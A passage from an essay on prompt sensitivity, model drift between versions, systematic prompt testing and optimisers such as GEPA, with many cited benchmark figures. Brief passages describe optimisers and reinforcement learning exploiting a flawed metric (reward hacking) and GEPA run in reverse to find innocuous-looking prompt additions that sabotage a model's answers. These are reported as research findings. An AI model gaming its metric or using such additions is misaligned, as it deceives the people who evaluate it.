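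Not all of these changes involve a correct answer. GPT-3.5 answered 9.1% of SimpleQA questions correctly in the original wording and 6.8% by majority vote across the wordings, but its result changed on 21.8% of the questions. It can have gained or lost a correct answer on at most 15.9% (9.1 plus 6.8). The other changes, on at least 5.9% of the questions, were between a wrong answer and no answer, which Faghih and colleagues count as different results. A model can also be consistent by being wrong every time. GPT-4.1-mini, the model behind Hua and colleagues' 88% on SimpleQA, got only about 16% of such questions right in Faghih and colleagues' tests.

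A deployer needs the average when choosing between two models or estimating how many messages the assistant will misfile in a year, but an employee who asks whether a particular contract has expired needs that answer to be right, however the question is phrased. The firm can settle on one wording for its own instructions, but it cannot control how employees write their questions, so editing its prompt cannot remove the source of variation that Faghih and colleagues describe.

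There is usually no single best wording. Sadrieh tested four models and found that one template was rarely the best or the worst for every example. On average, 54% of the variability in individual results came from the combination of a template with a particular example, so a wording that fixes one case may make another worse.

Results that depend on a fixed cut-off are especially sensitive to prompt wording, because a small change in a score can turn a yes into a no. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) used a language model to label work tasks by their exposure to automation, and tested three rewordings of the system prompt on 1,000 tasks. The rewordings left 84–89% of the yes/no labels unchanged, while 96–98% of the tasks stayed within one step of their original level on the underlying scale.

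In medicine, one changed answer can matter more than average accuracy. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) tested general and medical models on reworded exam questions and found that they usually tolerated synonyms but often failed when sentences were rearranged. In one example, a model correctly diagnosed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease in a 72-year-old smoker with a productive cough, wheezing and a barrel chest, both from the original text and from a version with synonyms. When the sentences were reordered, it diagnosed fluid in the lungs. With the synonyms, it also stopped using the field names that the prompt required, so a format check would have recorded a failure despite the correct diagnosis. The models included GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, so the results are a poor guide to the models a hospital would buy now.

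### Newer models

Evidence on recent models is thinner. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks and measured how far accuracy fell under the most damaging change of each kind:

| Kind of change | Claude Opus 4.5, average drop (%) | GPT-5, average drop (%) |
|---|---|---|
| typos, split or merged words, extra spaces | 6.5 | 9.3 |
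| special characters before and after the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| added personas, emotional phrases or explanations | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| rewording | 0.4 | 5.7 |

Rewording hardly affected Claude Opus 4.5, but misspelt or broken words did. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which probably made it look more fragile than it is in ordinary use. Across all the models in the study, a single kind of change altered the ranking in 63% of cases.

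Romanou and colleagues also divide the variance in correctness into two parts, one from some questions being harder than others and one from the same question getting different results under different prompts. If a model always gets 60 of 100 questions right, always gets 13 wrong, and gets each of the other 27 right under half of the prompts, then prompts account for about 35% of the variance. In *Brittlebench* the share reached about half for some models. That is an upper limit, because each prompt ran only once and some of the differences may be random. Random variation can be considerable. When Mehta ran identical prompts five times with sampling switched on, 42% of them produced more than one answer.

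*AlienBench* (Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen, 2026) covers the most recent models. Each model describes an alien creature, and its score is the number of features, out of ten, that differ in kind from those of animals on Earth. Across six wordings of the request, GPT-6 Astra's average score ranged from 2.1 to 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5's from 3.8 to 6.6. Rank correlations between pairs of wordings, calculated across ten models, ranged from 0.58 to 0.97, with a median of 0.75. Each model wrote only ten descriptions for each new wording, so chance contributed to these differences.

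Some of the differences may also be legitimate. Every model scored higher when the request was for an "organism" on "a planet other than Earth" instead of a "creature" on "an alien planet". A fungus is an organism, but few people would call it a creature, so a model whose answers change with the wording may be interpreting the request correctly. The definition of prompt sensitivity assumes that two prompts mean the same thing, which is hard to establish for open-ended requests.

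### Training models to ignore wording

A provider can try to make a model less sensitive to wording by changing its weights, usually by training it on several phrasings of each instruction. Sadrieh found that for 57% of the weights, at least two phrasings would have moved the weight in opposite directions. Averaging these changes, as ordinary training does, cancelled about a fifth of the total adjustment.

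Sadrieh therefore adapted two methods from research on merging separately trained models to resolve such conflicts before updating the weights. When training could adjust all the weights, these methods nearly halved the variance in results on individual examples, with little loss of average accuracy. Adding more phrasings to the training data produced the largest gains in accuracy but did not reliably make individual answers more consistent.

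### When the model changes and the prompt does not

Even a carefully tested prompt can stop working when the provider replaces the model behind it. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, sent identical prompts to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. In one task, they told the models to reason step by step about whether a number was prime. On 500 primes and 500 composite numbers, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4's average reply shrank from 638 characters to about four characters because the June version skipped the reasoning and gave only an answer.

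According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, the first version of the study tested only primes and reported an even larger drop in accuracy, from 97.6% to 2.4%. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that a test in which the right answer is always yes cannot distinguish skill from a habit of saying yes. They tested GPT-4 on 500 composite numbers with no factor below 30. The March version almost always called them prime, and the June version almost always called them composite. Even the long replies from March typically listed the divisors to try without doing the divisions. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the model's behavior had changed, but that the study did not show a loss of capability.

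Chen and colleagues' revised test, with composites included, does not fully resolve this objection. They drew the composites evenly from those between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two-thirds of these end in an even digit or a 5. A program that called those numbers composite and all others prime would score about 84%, almost exactly what the March version scored, so the score alone does not show that the model could test for primes. It may have done more than check the last digit, since Chen and colleagues inspected eight of its replies and found mostly sound reasoning with some arithmetic errors.

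The revised test does show that asking the model to reason step by step stopped working. The instruction raised the March version's accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%, but raised the June version's by only 0.1 percentage points.

Other tasks in the study show changes that are more likely to break a product. Chen and colleagues asked for only code and sent the replies straight to an automatic judge. GPT-4's pass rate fell from 52% in March to 10% in June because the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks. With the marks removed, 70% of the June programs passed. The code had improved, but any software that expected bare code would have failed far more often. In another test, GPT-4 had to put a yes or no in square brackets. It complied 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June, when it had started to capitalise the word.

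Average accuracy again hid changes in individual answers. Between versions, GPT-4's accuracy on questions from a US medical licensing exam fell by about four points, but 12.2% of its answers changed. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by less than a point, but 27.9% of its answers changed. Some of this is chance, since the same version of GPT-3.5, run twice on an opinion survey, gave different answers to 3–7% of questions.

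Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that such drift is a serious problem for deployers, whether or not it reflects a change in capability. A company whose product has broken gains little from knowing that another prompt would still work. At the time, OpenAI offered model versions that did not change, but kept them available for only a few months. Deployers can at least detect breakages by running regression tests, which repeat the same set of cases after every change.

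### Techniques that stop helping

General advice on writing prompts can go out of date as well. Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026), in *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, compared older and newer models from three families on 195 programming tasks. They added one of four techniques to a plain request for a function:

- few-shot prompting, which adds two examples of inputs and outputs
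- chain-of-thought prompting, which asks for step-by-step reasoning
- contrastive chain-of-thought prompting, which also includes right and wrong worked examples
- an adapted program-of-thought prompt, which asks for the reasoning itself in code

Averaged over three runs, the number of tasks solved changed as follows, relative to the plain request:

| Technique | GPT-3.5 Turbo → GPT-4o | Qwen2 7B → Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral-7B → Mistral-Large |
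|---|---|---|---|
| few-shot | +10.2% → +2.8% | −5.5% → +2.4% | +11.0% → +11.8% |
| chain-of-thought | −1.2% → −2.0% | −3.2% → −1.3% | +10.0% → −3.8% |
| contrastive chain-of-thought | +8.2% → +9.3% | −5.1% → +6.4% | +6.6% → +12.2% |
| program-of-thought | −7.3% → −3.2% | +0.5% → −1.7% | +7.9% → −4.2% |

Rudyk and colleagues conclude that the effect of prompting techniques changes differently in each model family as newer versions appear. They suggest that newer GPT models benefit less from these prompts because training has already built in the reasoning and instruction-following that the prompts used to supply. The few-shot results fit this explanation, but the contrastive prompts helped GPT-4o slightly more than its predecessor. The differences are also small in absolute terms. With examples in the prompt, GPT-4o solved 88 tasks in one run and 82 in another, compared with 81 to 84 without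 them. Mistral-Large has about 123 billion weights and its supposed predecessor has 7 billion, so that comparison reflects size as much as age. The newer models in the study all date from 2024.

Chain-of-thought prompting has the clearest record of becoming less useful with newer models. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) collects earlier results, including those of Meincke and colleagues (2025), who found that it helped ordinary models, especially older or smaller ones, but made a negligible difference to models trained to reason before answering. Khan (2025) found that a version with added constraints helped GPT-4o but not GPT-5. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) reports much smaller gains than earlier studies even for models of 7 to 8 billion weights, though only on one set of school mathematics problems.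 The likely reason is that recent models often write out their reasoning without being asked.

Such techniques can still improve or worsen the newest models' results. In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025), chain-of-thought prompts improved GPT-5-Thinking's results on a planning task but worsened those of GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. With these prompts, GPT-5-mini far more often declined to give a solution or asked for clarification. A deployer who switches between these models, even within the same provider's range, cannot assume that a technique will have the same effect.

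## How systematic prompt construction differs from ad hoc prompting

Deployers have to test a technique to find out whether it helps a particular model, but most prompts get very little testing. Typically, somebody writes a prompt, reads one or two replies and changes the wording until a reply looks right. This works well for a question that comes up once, but not for a product such as the email assistant, where a good answer about one inbox is weak evidence that the prompt will work on another.

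Dingler (2026), in *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting*, argues that prompt engineering and programmatic prompting are different activities. Dingler describes prompt engineering as a technique of interaction, in which a person reads each output and decides whether to try again, and programmatic prompting as a branch of software engineering. Programmatic prompting needs a specification of what the prompt must achieve and a reference set, a fixed collection of inputs with pass criteria on which the team scores every version. It also needs version control, review of changes, monitoring, and a way to return to an earlier version.

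| | Ad hoc prompting | Systematic construction |
|---|---|---|
| Object of the work | one prompt in one conversation | stored prompts and the system around them |
| Judge of success | the author, reading one output | tests on many inputs, then monitoring |
| Meaning of success | it worked on the author's input | a measured pass rate on the reference set |
| Lifespan | one session | years, across several models |
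| Cost of failure | another try | an incident |

An incident can be expensive. Dingler cites a Canadian tribunal that held Air Canada to a refund policy its support chatbot had invented.

Dingler treats systematic and ad hoc prompting as different in kind. Going from five test cases to five thousand turns a poor estimate of a prompt's pass rate into a good one, but a team without written criteria has no pass rate to estimate and cannot define what would make a new version worse than the old one. That seems right, although many developers probably work in between, for example by keeping a dozen awkward emails as test inputs and rereading the model's replies after each edit.

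### How people write prompts now

Dingler's position paper takes most of its evidence from other people's studies. According to the paper, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2023) found that people without AI expertise tried changes opportunistically, judged them by anecdote and did not accumulate improvements. Liang and colleagues (2025) studied twenty professional developers and found that even those who had written dozens of prompts could not reliably predict how a model would react to the next one.

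*Prompts as Software Engineering Artifacts* (Villamizar, Fischbach and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 74 software professionals about the prompts they use in their own work. More than 85% refined their prompts at least sometimes, and 68% stopped when the output seemed "good enough". Only 11% regularly reused prompts, and three people followed standards set by their organisation. Much of this is reasonable, because a programmer who wants help with one bug can check the answer and throw the prompt away.

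Ad hoc prompting is less reasonable for prompts that are part of a product. *Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) traced 1,262 changes to prompts in 243 GitHub repositories, all public Python projects with at least ten contributors. Programmers normally attach a short message to each change they save. Only 204 of the 931 messages (21.9%) mentioned the prompt, and 142 of those were as vague as "Tweak prompts". A developer who later wonders why a sentence is in the prompt will usually find no explanation.

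Tafreshipour and colleagues also looked for contradictions. In one project, a developer changed an instruction to write code 150 lines at a time but left a request for "the next 400 lines" at the end. In another, the prompt asked for chapters of a meaningful length and then for brevity. A language model flagged 205 suspicious changes, and human reviewers confirmed 15. *Prompt-with-Me* (Li, Sergeyuk and Izadi, 2025) cites the study as evidence that prompt edits "frequently" introduce inconsistencies. But 15 of 1,262 changes is about 1%, and even if the first screening missed several times as many, they would still be rare.

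The lack of tests is more worrying. Tafreshipour and colleagues tried to check whether documented prompt changes had the intended effect, and found usable test cases or example inputs in only 7 of 101 projects. Their data end in August 2024, and practice may have improved since, but *From Prompting to Engineering* (De Martino, Broccia and colleagues, 2026) still describes prompting in software development as largely informal. Its evidence for this is a workshop discussion among six participants.

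### Requirements that nobody wrote down

Additions were the most common edit in those repositories, more than three times as common as removals, so first versions of prompts probably leave a good deal out. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured what happens to the missing requirements. The study collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated 10 of the 20, in rotation, and a script or a second model checked the replies against all 20.

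In 41.1% of cases, models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. They did best on requirements about format (70.7%) and worst on those that apply only in certain situations (22.9%), such as warning a traveller about the weather.

These guesses could fail when the model changed. Accuracy fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, nearly twice the share for stated ones. When the prompt didn't ask for text that was easy to skim, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce it. A developer who had never written that requirement down would have had no reason to test for it.

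Models follow requirements less reliably when a prompt states many at once. They met a single stated requirement 98.7% of the time. With 19 in the prompt, GPT-4o met 85.0% on average, missing about three per reply, and Llama-3.3-70B met 79.7%, missing about four. Some requirements conflicted, but models also missed many that had no obvious conflict. Newer models can probably handle longer lists.

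Yang and colleagues searched for the best subset of requirements to state in the prompt. With Llama-3.3-70B, this raised average accuracy by 3.8 percentage points and shortened the prompts by more than 40%, partly by dropping requirements the model already met. Because the best subset depends on the model, a team needs to keep a complete list of requirements outside the prompt and test all of them whenever the model changes.

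### The five components in practice

Dingler divides systematic construction into five components. For the firm with the email assistant, the first is to keep the prompt as a file with an owner and a history. Besides the instructions, the file includes any worked examples, the code that decides which emails to insert, the randomness setting and the exact model version, because changing any of these can change the replies. "Version 12" then means one fixed combination. Version control records which words changed and when. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) put Anthropic's published archive of system prompts under version control so that readers can see how the text changed from one model to the next.

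The second component is the specification. To write it, the firm has to settle questions that the prompt left open, such as who counts as "outside the firm". The specification also defines what makes a message urgent, sets the format of the answer and limits its cost and delay. Because a model's replies vary, most of these requirements are statistical, for example that at least 95% of messages must receive the correct urgency label.

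The third component is the connections between calls to the model. Suppose the assistant uses four calls per question: one chooses which messages to fetch, one rates their urgency, one summarises the urgent ones and one writes the answer. Each call has a declared input and output. The rating call, for instance, must return a message number and one of three labels, and the firm's software rejects anything else. Constrained decoding can enforce this while the model generates, or ordinary code can repair the output afterwards. Dingler notes that constrained decoding guarantees correct syntax but can make the model's reasoning worse. Splitting the work also makes errors easier to locate, which matters because the chance of an error grows with each call. If each call succeeds 98% of the time and failures are independent, all four succeed only 92% of the time.

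The fourth step is evaluation, for which the firm could collect 200 past questions, each with the inbox as it stood at the time and the labels a careful employee would give. Code can check formats and labels, and a second model can judge the summaries once people have checked a sample of its verdicts. The firm runs the full set after every change and doesn't release a version that does worse than the current one. In Dingler's example, the reference set is refreshed every month from real traffic. This keeps the cases realistic, but the firm then has to rerun the old version on the new cases, because scores on different sets are not comparable.

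The last component is operation. The firm logs every call with the complete prompt, watches for warning signs such as a rise in rejected outputs, and gives each new version to a few employees first. If something goes wrong, it restores the previous version. It also plans for the provider replacing the model, since the same prompt can produce different results on a new one.

### The Grok incident of May 2025

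One edit to a system prompt can affect a great many conversations. On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot run by Elon Musk's company xAI on the social network X, began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts. Newsday (2025) reported that users had asked about the streaming service Max, video games and baseball. The computer scientist Jen Golbeck sent Grok a dog show photograph, asked whether it was true, and got an answer about attacks on white farmers.

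xAI explained the cause late the next day in a statement that VentureBeat quoted at length. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, somebody had modified the bot's prompt without authorisation, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company had a review process for prompt changes, which, in its words, "was circumvented in this incident". It promised three remedies:

- publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where anyone could comment on changes
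- adding checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review
- setting up a monitoring team that would work around the clock

Dingler uses the incident as an example of editing prompts without version control. By xAI's account, though, the company already had a review process and failed to enforce it. Such a process is easy to ignore if an employee can still put unreviewed text into the live product. According to Newsday, an employee had already changed Grok's instructions in February without asking anyone, and the new instructions required the chatbot to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump.

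Publishing system prompts also had limits. In July 2025 Grok produced antisemitic replies, and xAI blamed a passage in the system prompt. Willison found that this passage appeared nowhere in the history of the published prompts. xAI was copying prompts to the public site by hand, and Willison recommended that the site update automatically whenever a new prompt goes live.

The May edit affected answers on almost any subject, so a required test of a few dozen ordinary questions would probably have exposed it within minutes, though most faults are harder to detect.

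### What a pass rate proves

Suppose the author of the email prompt tries ten messages and all ten come out right. How bad could the prompt still be? Statisticians often answer with the Wilson interval, a range of true pass rates that are compatible with the result. For an observed pass rate p on n independent cases, the 95% interval is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

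When every case passes, the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval for the pass rate is n/(n + 3.84). For ten cases that is about 72%, so a prompt that passes all ten could still fail on more than a quarter of messages.

With 190 passes in 200 cases, the confidence interval for the pass rate runs from about 91% to 97%. If the specification requires 95%, the prompt has met it on the reference set, but the firm has not yet shown that it will do so on future mail. To show that, the prompt would need to pass at least 197 of the 200 cases. With fewer than 73 cases, even a perfect score would not be enough.

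Stricter requirements need far more test cases. Dingler's example of a well-managed prompt summarises support tickets and must produce validly formatted output for at least 99.5% of a set of 114 tickets. Even if all 114 passed, the true rate could be as low as about 97%. The threshold is sensible for deciding which version to release, but passing it is poor evidence that the prompt will produce valid output 99.5% of the time in use.

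By the same arithmetic, tests cannot establish that the assistant never forwards mail outside the firm, because 200 attempts without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 1.9%. The firm therefore needs code that checks the recipient's address. All these figures assume that the test messages resemble a random sample of future mail, which they won't if the author picked them.

Comparing two versions of a prompt requires looking at individual test cases. Suppose version 12 passes 190 of 200 cases and version 13 passes 194. If version 13 fixed four cases and broke none, chance alone would produce a split that lopsided about one time in eight. If it fixed nine and broke five, the evidence for improvement is even weaker, and developers should examine the five new failures before releasing it. De Martino and colleagues list as an open question which changes in behaviour should count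 as regressions when a model's output already varies from run to run.

Testing also costs money. The bill grows with the number of cases, the number of replies sampled for each case, and the number of model calls behind each reply. With 200 cases, five samples and four calls, one change to the prompt requires

200 × 5 × 4 = 4,000 calls

At one cent per call, each wording the firm tries would cost $40. The five samples show how consistently the assistant responds to a given message, but they do not replace new messages, so the firm cannot treat its 1,000 results as independent cases.

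Ordinary software tests cost almost nothing to run, but teams have to pay to test a prompt each time they change it. Dingler thinks this difference explains why so few teams test their prompts, since they see the bill but not the failures that testing prevents. The explanation is plausible, but Dingler presents it as an untested hypothesis. A firm can reduce the cost by trying each new wording on a few cases first and running the full set only if it does well.

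### Letting software rewrite the prompt

Once a team has a specification and a reference set, it can leave the wording to a program such as DSPy, a framework that Khattab and colleagues introduced in 2023. The developer writes a signature, which is a short declaration of the input and output, such as "email in, urgency label and reason out", and supplies example inputs and a metric, a function that scores each output. An optimiser then tries different instructions and worked examples, scores each combination and returns the best one. If the model changes, the developer keeps the signature and runs the optimiser again. As Dingler points out, the optimiser cannot start without examples and a metric, so a team has to define success before using it.

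The optimiser MIPROv2 chooses instructions and worked examples together, using a statistical model of which combinations look promising. It learns mainly from scores. A score of zero gives no hint of what went wrong, but an error message or a grader's comment often does. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, introduced an optimiser that uses this text. Applied to the email assistant, it would work as follows:

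1. Split the examples into a feedback set and a validation set, and score the starting prompt on every validation case.
2. Choose an existing prompt to improve, and run it on a few feedback examples.
3. Record the model's reasoning and outputs, the scores, and comments such as "missed a deadline mentioned in the attachment".
4. Give all this to a language model, which works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt.
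5. Run the new prompt on the same few examples. If it scores higher than its parent, score it on the whole validation set and add it to the pool.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out, then return the prompt with the best average on the validation set.

The method of choosing a prompt in step 2 makes a large difference. Suppose prompt A handles emails 1, 2 and 3 correctly, B handles 1 and 2, and C handles only 4. A search that always improved the best prompt would never return to C, the only one that gets email 4 right. GEPA keeps every prompt that is the best on at least one case, unless another prompt does at least as well on every case and better on at least one. Here it drops B, then picks A with probability 3/4 and C with probability 1/4, in proportion to the number of cases each one leads. Economists call a set like {A, C} a Pareto frontier, and GEPA is short for Genetic-Pareto.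 In Agrawal and colleagues' tests on four benchmarks, this rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always improving the best prompt.

### How well GEPA works

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with MIPROv2 and with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that adjusts a model's weights according to its scores. These are the results for Qwen3 8B, a small open model, in per cent:

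| Benchmark | Starting prompt | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 |
| HoVer (checking claims against several documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 47.3 | 52.3 |
| PUPA (getting help without revealing private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 91.9 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 20.0 | 32.0 |
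| LiveBench-Math (mathematics) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 46.6 | 52.0 |

GEPA beat GRPO on five of the six benchmarks and by about six points on average. It lost on AIME-2025, and its lead on LiveBench-Math was under one point. The large gains came on tasks that involve searching documents or handling private data, where a prompt can include a procedure the model would not have produced on its own. For example, GEPA's HotpotQA prompt for GPT-4.1 Mini included an instruction to use the second search to look for what the first had missed instead of rephrasing the question. Competition mathematics offers fewer such shortcuts, which may be why changing the weights helped more there. But AIME-2025 has only 30 problems, so a gap of six points amounts to about two problems.

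Agrawal and colleagues report that GEPA also needed up to 35 times fewer runs than GRPO. That figure comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 runs and GRPO used 24,000. GEPA's whole search took about 3,900 runs per benchmark on average, roughly a sixth as many as GRPO. Most of GEPA's runs were used to score candidates on the validation set.

On GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA raised the average from 53.0% to 65.2%, and MIPROv2 raised it to 58.7%. Prompts that GEPA had optimised for Qwen3 8B reached 62.0% on GPT-4.1 Mini without changes. A GEPA variant that also merges parts of different prompts did best on GPT-4.1 Mini, but on Qwen3 8B it scored 28.2% on IFBench, well below the starting prompt.

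Several groups have rerun GEPA as a baseline for their own improvements. *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) tested two models on five benchmarks. Between them, its variants scored highest in seven of the ten comparisons, with fewer full validations. *Batching the Reflective Optimization Loop* (2026) sped up the search three to four times by having GEPA generate several rewrites in parallel, and most of the parallel settings matched or beat the original on held-out tests. These studies compare GEPA with altered versions of itself, so they support the general method more than the claim that it outperforms reinforcement learning.

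Other optimisers have a mixed record. Yang and colleagues tried both COPRO (an earlier DSPy optimiser) and an OpenAI tool that rewrites a prompt without running it. Together, they improved two tasks by an average of 2.8 points but made the third worse by 1.1. When COPRO received a separate check for each requirement instead of a general rating from 1 to 10, the average gain rose to 5.8 points, which suggests that good feedback matters at least as much as the search method.

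### Overfitting to the reference set

An optimiser that tries many prompts on the same cases will find some that do well by luck. Suppose 30 prompts all have a true pass rate of 80%, and a team scores each on 50 cases. If their results vary independently, the best will score about 91% on average. Prompts tested on the same cases tend to fail on the same ones, so the gap is usually smaller in practice, but the best score is still higher than the prompt's true pass rate.

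Chen, Wang and Chen (2026) point out in *AdaGEPA* that, during the search for a better prompt, a rewrite can fix the few examples that led to it and still do no better on the full validation set, because it leaves other errors in place or breaks something that worked. They improved average validation scores on six benchmarks by replacing at most one example in each small batch with one that targets a known weakness of the current prompt.

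The standard protection is a third set of cases that the optimiser never uses. *A Reproducible Optimisation Protocol for Calibrating Prompt-Based Large Language Model Workflows* (2026), which applies GEPA to the screening of research papers, gave the optimiser 59 training and 59 validation examples and kept 1,076 for the final test. It also repeated the procedure on five splits of the data. This protection weakens each time a team uses the final test to choose between prompts.

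A held-out set does not help when the metric is wrong. If the firm's metric counts only how many urgent messages the assistant finds, a prompt that labels every message urgent gets a perfect score on any set of cases. Reinforcement learning also exploits such loopholes, but it leaves the result in the model's weights. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) applied both GEPA and reinforcement learning to the same model. Its title refers to the advantage of prompts, which is that people can read what the optimiser produced, though this helps only if someone does read it. Dingler adds that an optimiser should never write its own reference set or metric, since it would then optimise towards its own blind spots.

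### Wording that nobody can explain

*Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (Holtzman and Tan, 2025) distinguishes tuning a prompt until it works, often without trying to understand why, from testing a falsifiable claim about what a given wording does. Optimisers mostly tune. Li and colleagues note that automatically generated prompts are often ambiguous, need human checking and do not always beat prompts carefully written by hand.

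GEPA's prompts are usually easy to read, but a readable instruction is not necessarily the reason for a better score. Agrawal and colleagues demonstrated this by running GEPA in reverse to find harmless-looking additions that would make a model fail. Adding irrelevant trivia and a strict answer-format rule cut GPT-5 Mini's score on AIME-2025 from 76% to 10%. Nobody would have predicted this from reading the prompt, and the cause became clear only from the outputs, most of which ended with the format rule's placeholder instead of an answer.

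Dingler ran GEPA on eight support tickets and found a simpler defect. The winning prompt contained some of the rewriting model's deliberations and broke off in the middle of a guideline. No part of the loop checked for this, so every later run would have included the stray text. The winning prompt classified seven tickets correctly and the starting prompt six, a difference much too small to show an improvement.

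A team can learn what a sentence in a prompt does by deleting it and running the reference set again, which takes another few thousand calls. It can also limit how much changes at once. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) describes SkillOpt, an optimiser that makes a limited number of edits per step and keeps them only if they beat the best earlier score on held-out cases. Small edits are much easier for a reviewer to follow than a complete rewrite.

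### Whether better models make this unnecessary

The most serious objection to systematic prompt construction is that models keep getting better at inferring what people mean. Yang and colleagues' results partly support this. The reasoning model o3-mini guessed 44.7% of unstated requirements, about a fifth more than Llama-3.3-70B. Today's models are much stronger than either, so careful phrasing has probably already lost some of its value.

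Dingler replies that better models lead people to build more ambitious systems, and that compilers improved for sixty years without making software engineering unnecessary. The compiler comparison is an analogy rather than evidence. Models could still take over much of the work, including drafting specifications and test cases, and GEPA already does part of it.

But even the most capable model can only guess at what the firm leaves out of its prompt, such as whether external accountants count as outsiders. If the guess is right, the firm will not notice that it was relying on a guess until a new version of the model guesses differently.

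## How reliably models follow a system prompt

Even if the firm writes everything down, including that the external accountants count as outsiders, the email assistant will still break some of its rules. This will happen even when nobody has planted an instruction in an email and no employee has asked for anything the rules forbid. Researchers have studied three reasons: the prompt may contain too many rules, the conversation may have gone on too long, or a rule may conflict with a habit the model acquired in training.

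### Many rules at once

A model that keeps each rule 99% of the time sounds dependable. But if a reply has to satisfy 50 such rules, and failures are independent, the chance that it satisfies all of them is only

0.99^50 ≈ 0.61

To raise that to 95%, each rule would have to hold 99.9% of the time.

Models follow most rules less than 99% of the time, even when given only one. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) lists how often GPT-4o followed single instructions. The model always obeyed a ban on commas, but it was less reliable at including a keyword (98%), avoiding another (95%), and producing the right number of sentences (73%), paragraphs (87%) and bullet points (88%). The product of the last five rates is 52%, so a prompt with those five rules would fail about half the time.

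*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) reports how 20 models performed on IFScale, the best-known test with long lists of instructions. Each prompt asked for a business report that included every word on a list of 10 to 500, and software counted how many appeared. With 500 words, the best model included 68%. The reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were nearly perfect up to about 150 words and then declined, while GPT-4o declined early. When models missed a word, they usually left it out rather than using a variant such as a plural. They missed words late in the list more often than early ones, especially when the list had 150 to 200 words.

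Those scores are out of date. The monitoring company Arize repeated the test in May 2026 and found that current models included all 500 words. According to Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026), GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words in lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip at 4,000. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half of 5,000, and DeepSeek V4 Pro began to drop words at around 750. This is a large improvement, but a model that includes 99% of 5,000 words still omits 50. Including a word is also among the easiest rules to follow, because the model only has to do it once, anywhere in the report.

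Results look much worse when a single failure spoils the reply. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked for a short essay under 10 to 160 rules. Five rules were always present, including a word-count range, an exact number of paragraphs and a fixed closing sentence. The rest required or banned particular words. The table gives the share of essays that met every rule:

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
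|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 75% | 24% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92% | 83% | 31% | 2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85% | 59% | 12% | 0% |

Compounding explains only part of this decline. Claude Sonnet 5 kept all ten rules in 94% of essays, which implies that it kept each rule about 99.4% of the time if failures are independent. At that rate it would have kept all 40 rules in 77% of essays, but it did so in only 24%. The individual rules must therefore have become harder to keep as the list grew, even though the added ones were the simple kind. One reason may be that every required word takes up room in an essay of limited length.

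Moving the rules from the system prompt to the user's message did not reliably help models follow them. With 160 rules, the share that Claude Haiku followed rose by 6.6 percentage points, Gemini's fell by 8.7, and Claude Sonnet 5's did not clearly change.

### When failures are not independent

Multiplying the rates is justified only if rules fail independently. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models on prompts with 1 to 12 rules, drawn from 36 kinds, and checked every reply with code. Most pairs of rules failed almost independently. The average correlation between failures was 0.07, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that two rules always fail together.

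The exceptions were rules that depend on the same feature of the text. A rule that fixed the number of sentences and a rule that required the sentences' first letters to spell a word had a correlation of about 0.5, because one extra sentence breaks both. The email assistant's rules can be linked in the same way. A summary that skips a message with a deadline breaks both the rule to give every message a line and the rule to state every deadline.

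Failures also cluster more in some models than in others. Across all the prompts, Gemini 3.1 Pro followed 42% of individual rules and Llama 3.1 405B followed 46%, but Gemini followed every rule in 39% of its replies and Llama did so in only 12%. Gemini broke rules in fewer replies than Llama, but when it did, it broke more of them on average. A firm that needs every rule followed would do better with Gemini, despite its lower score on individual rules.

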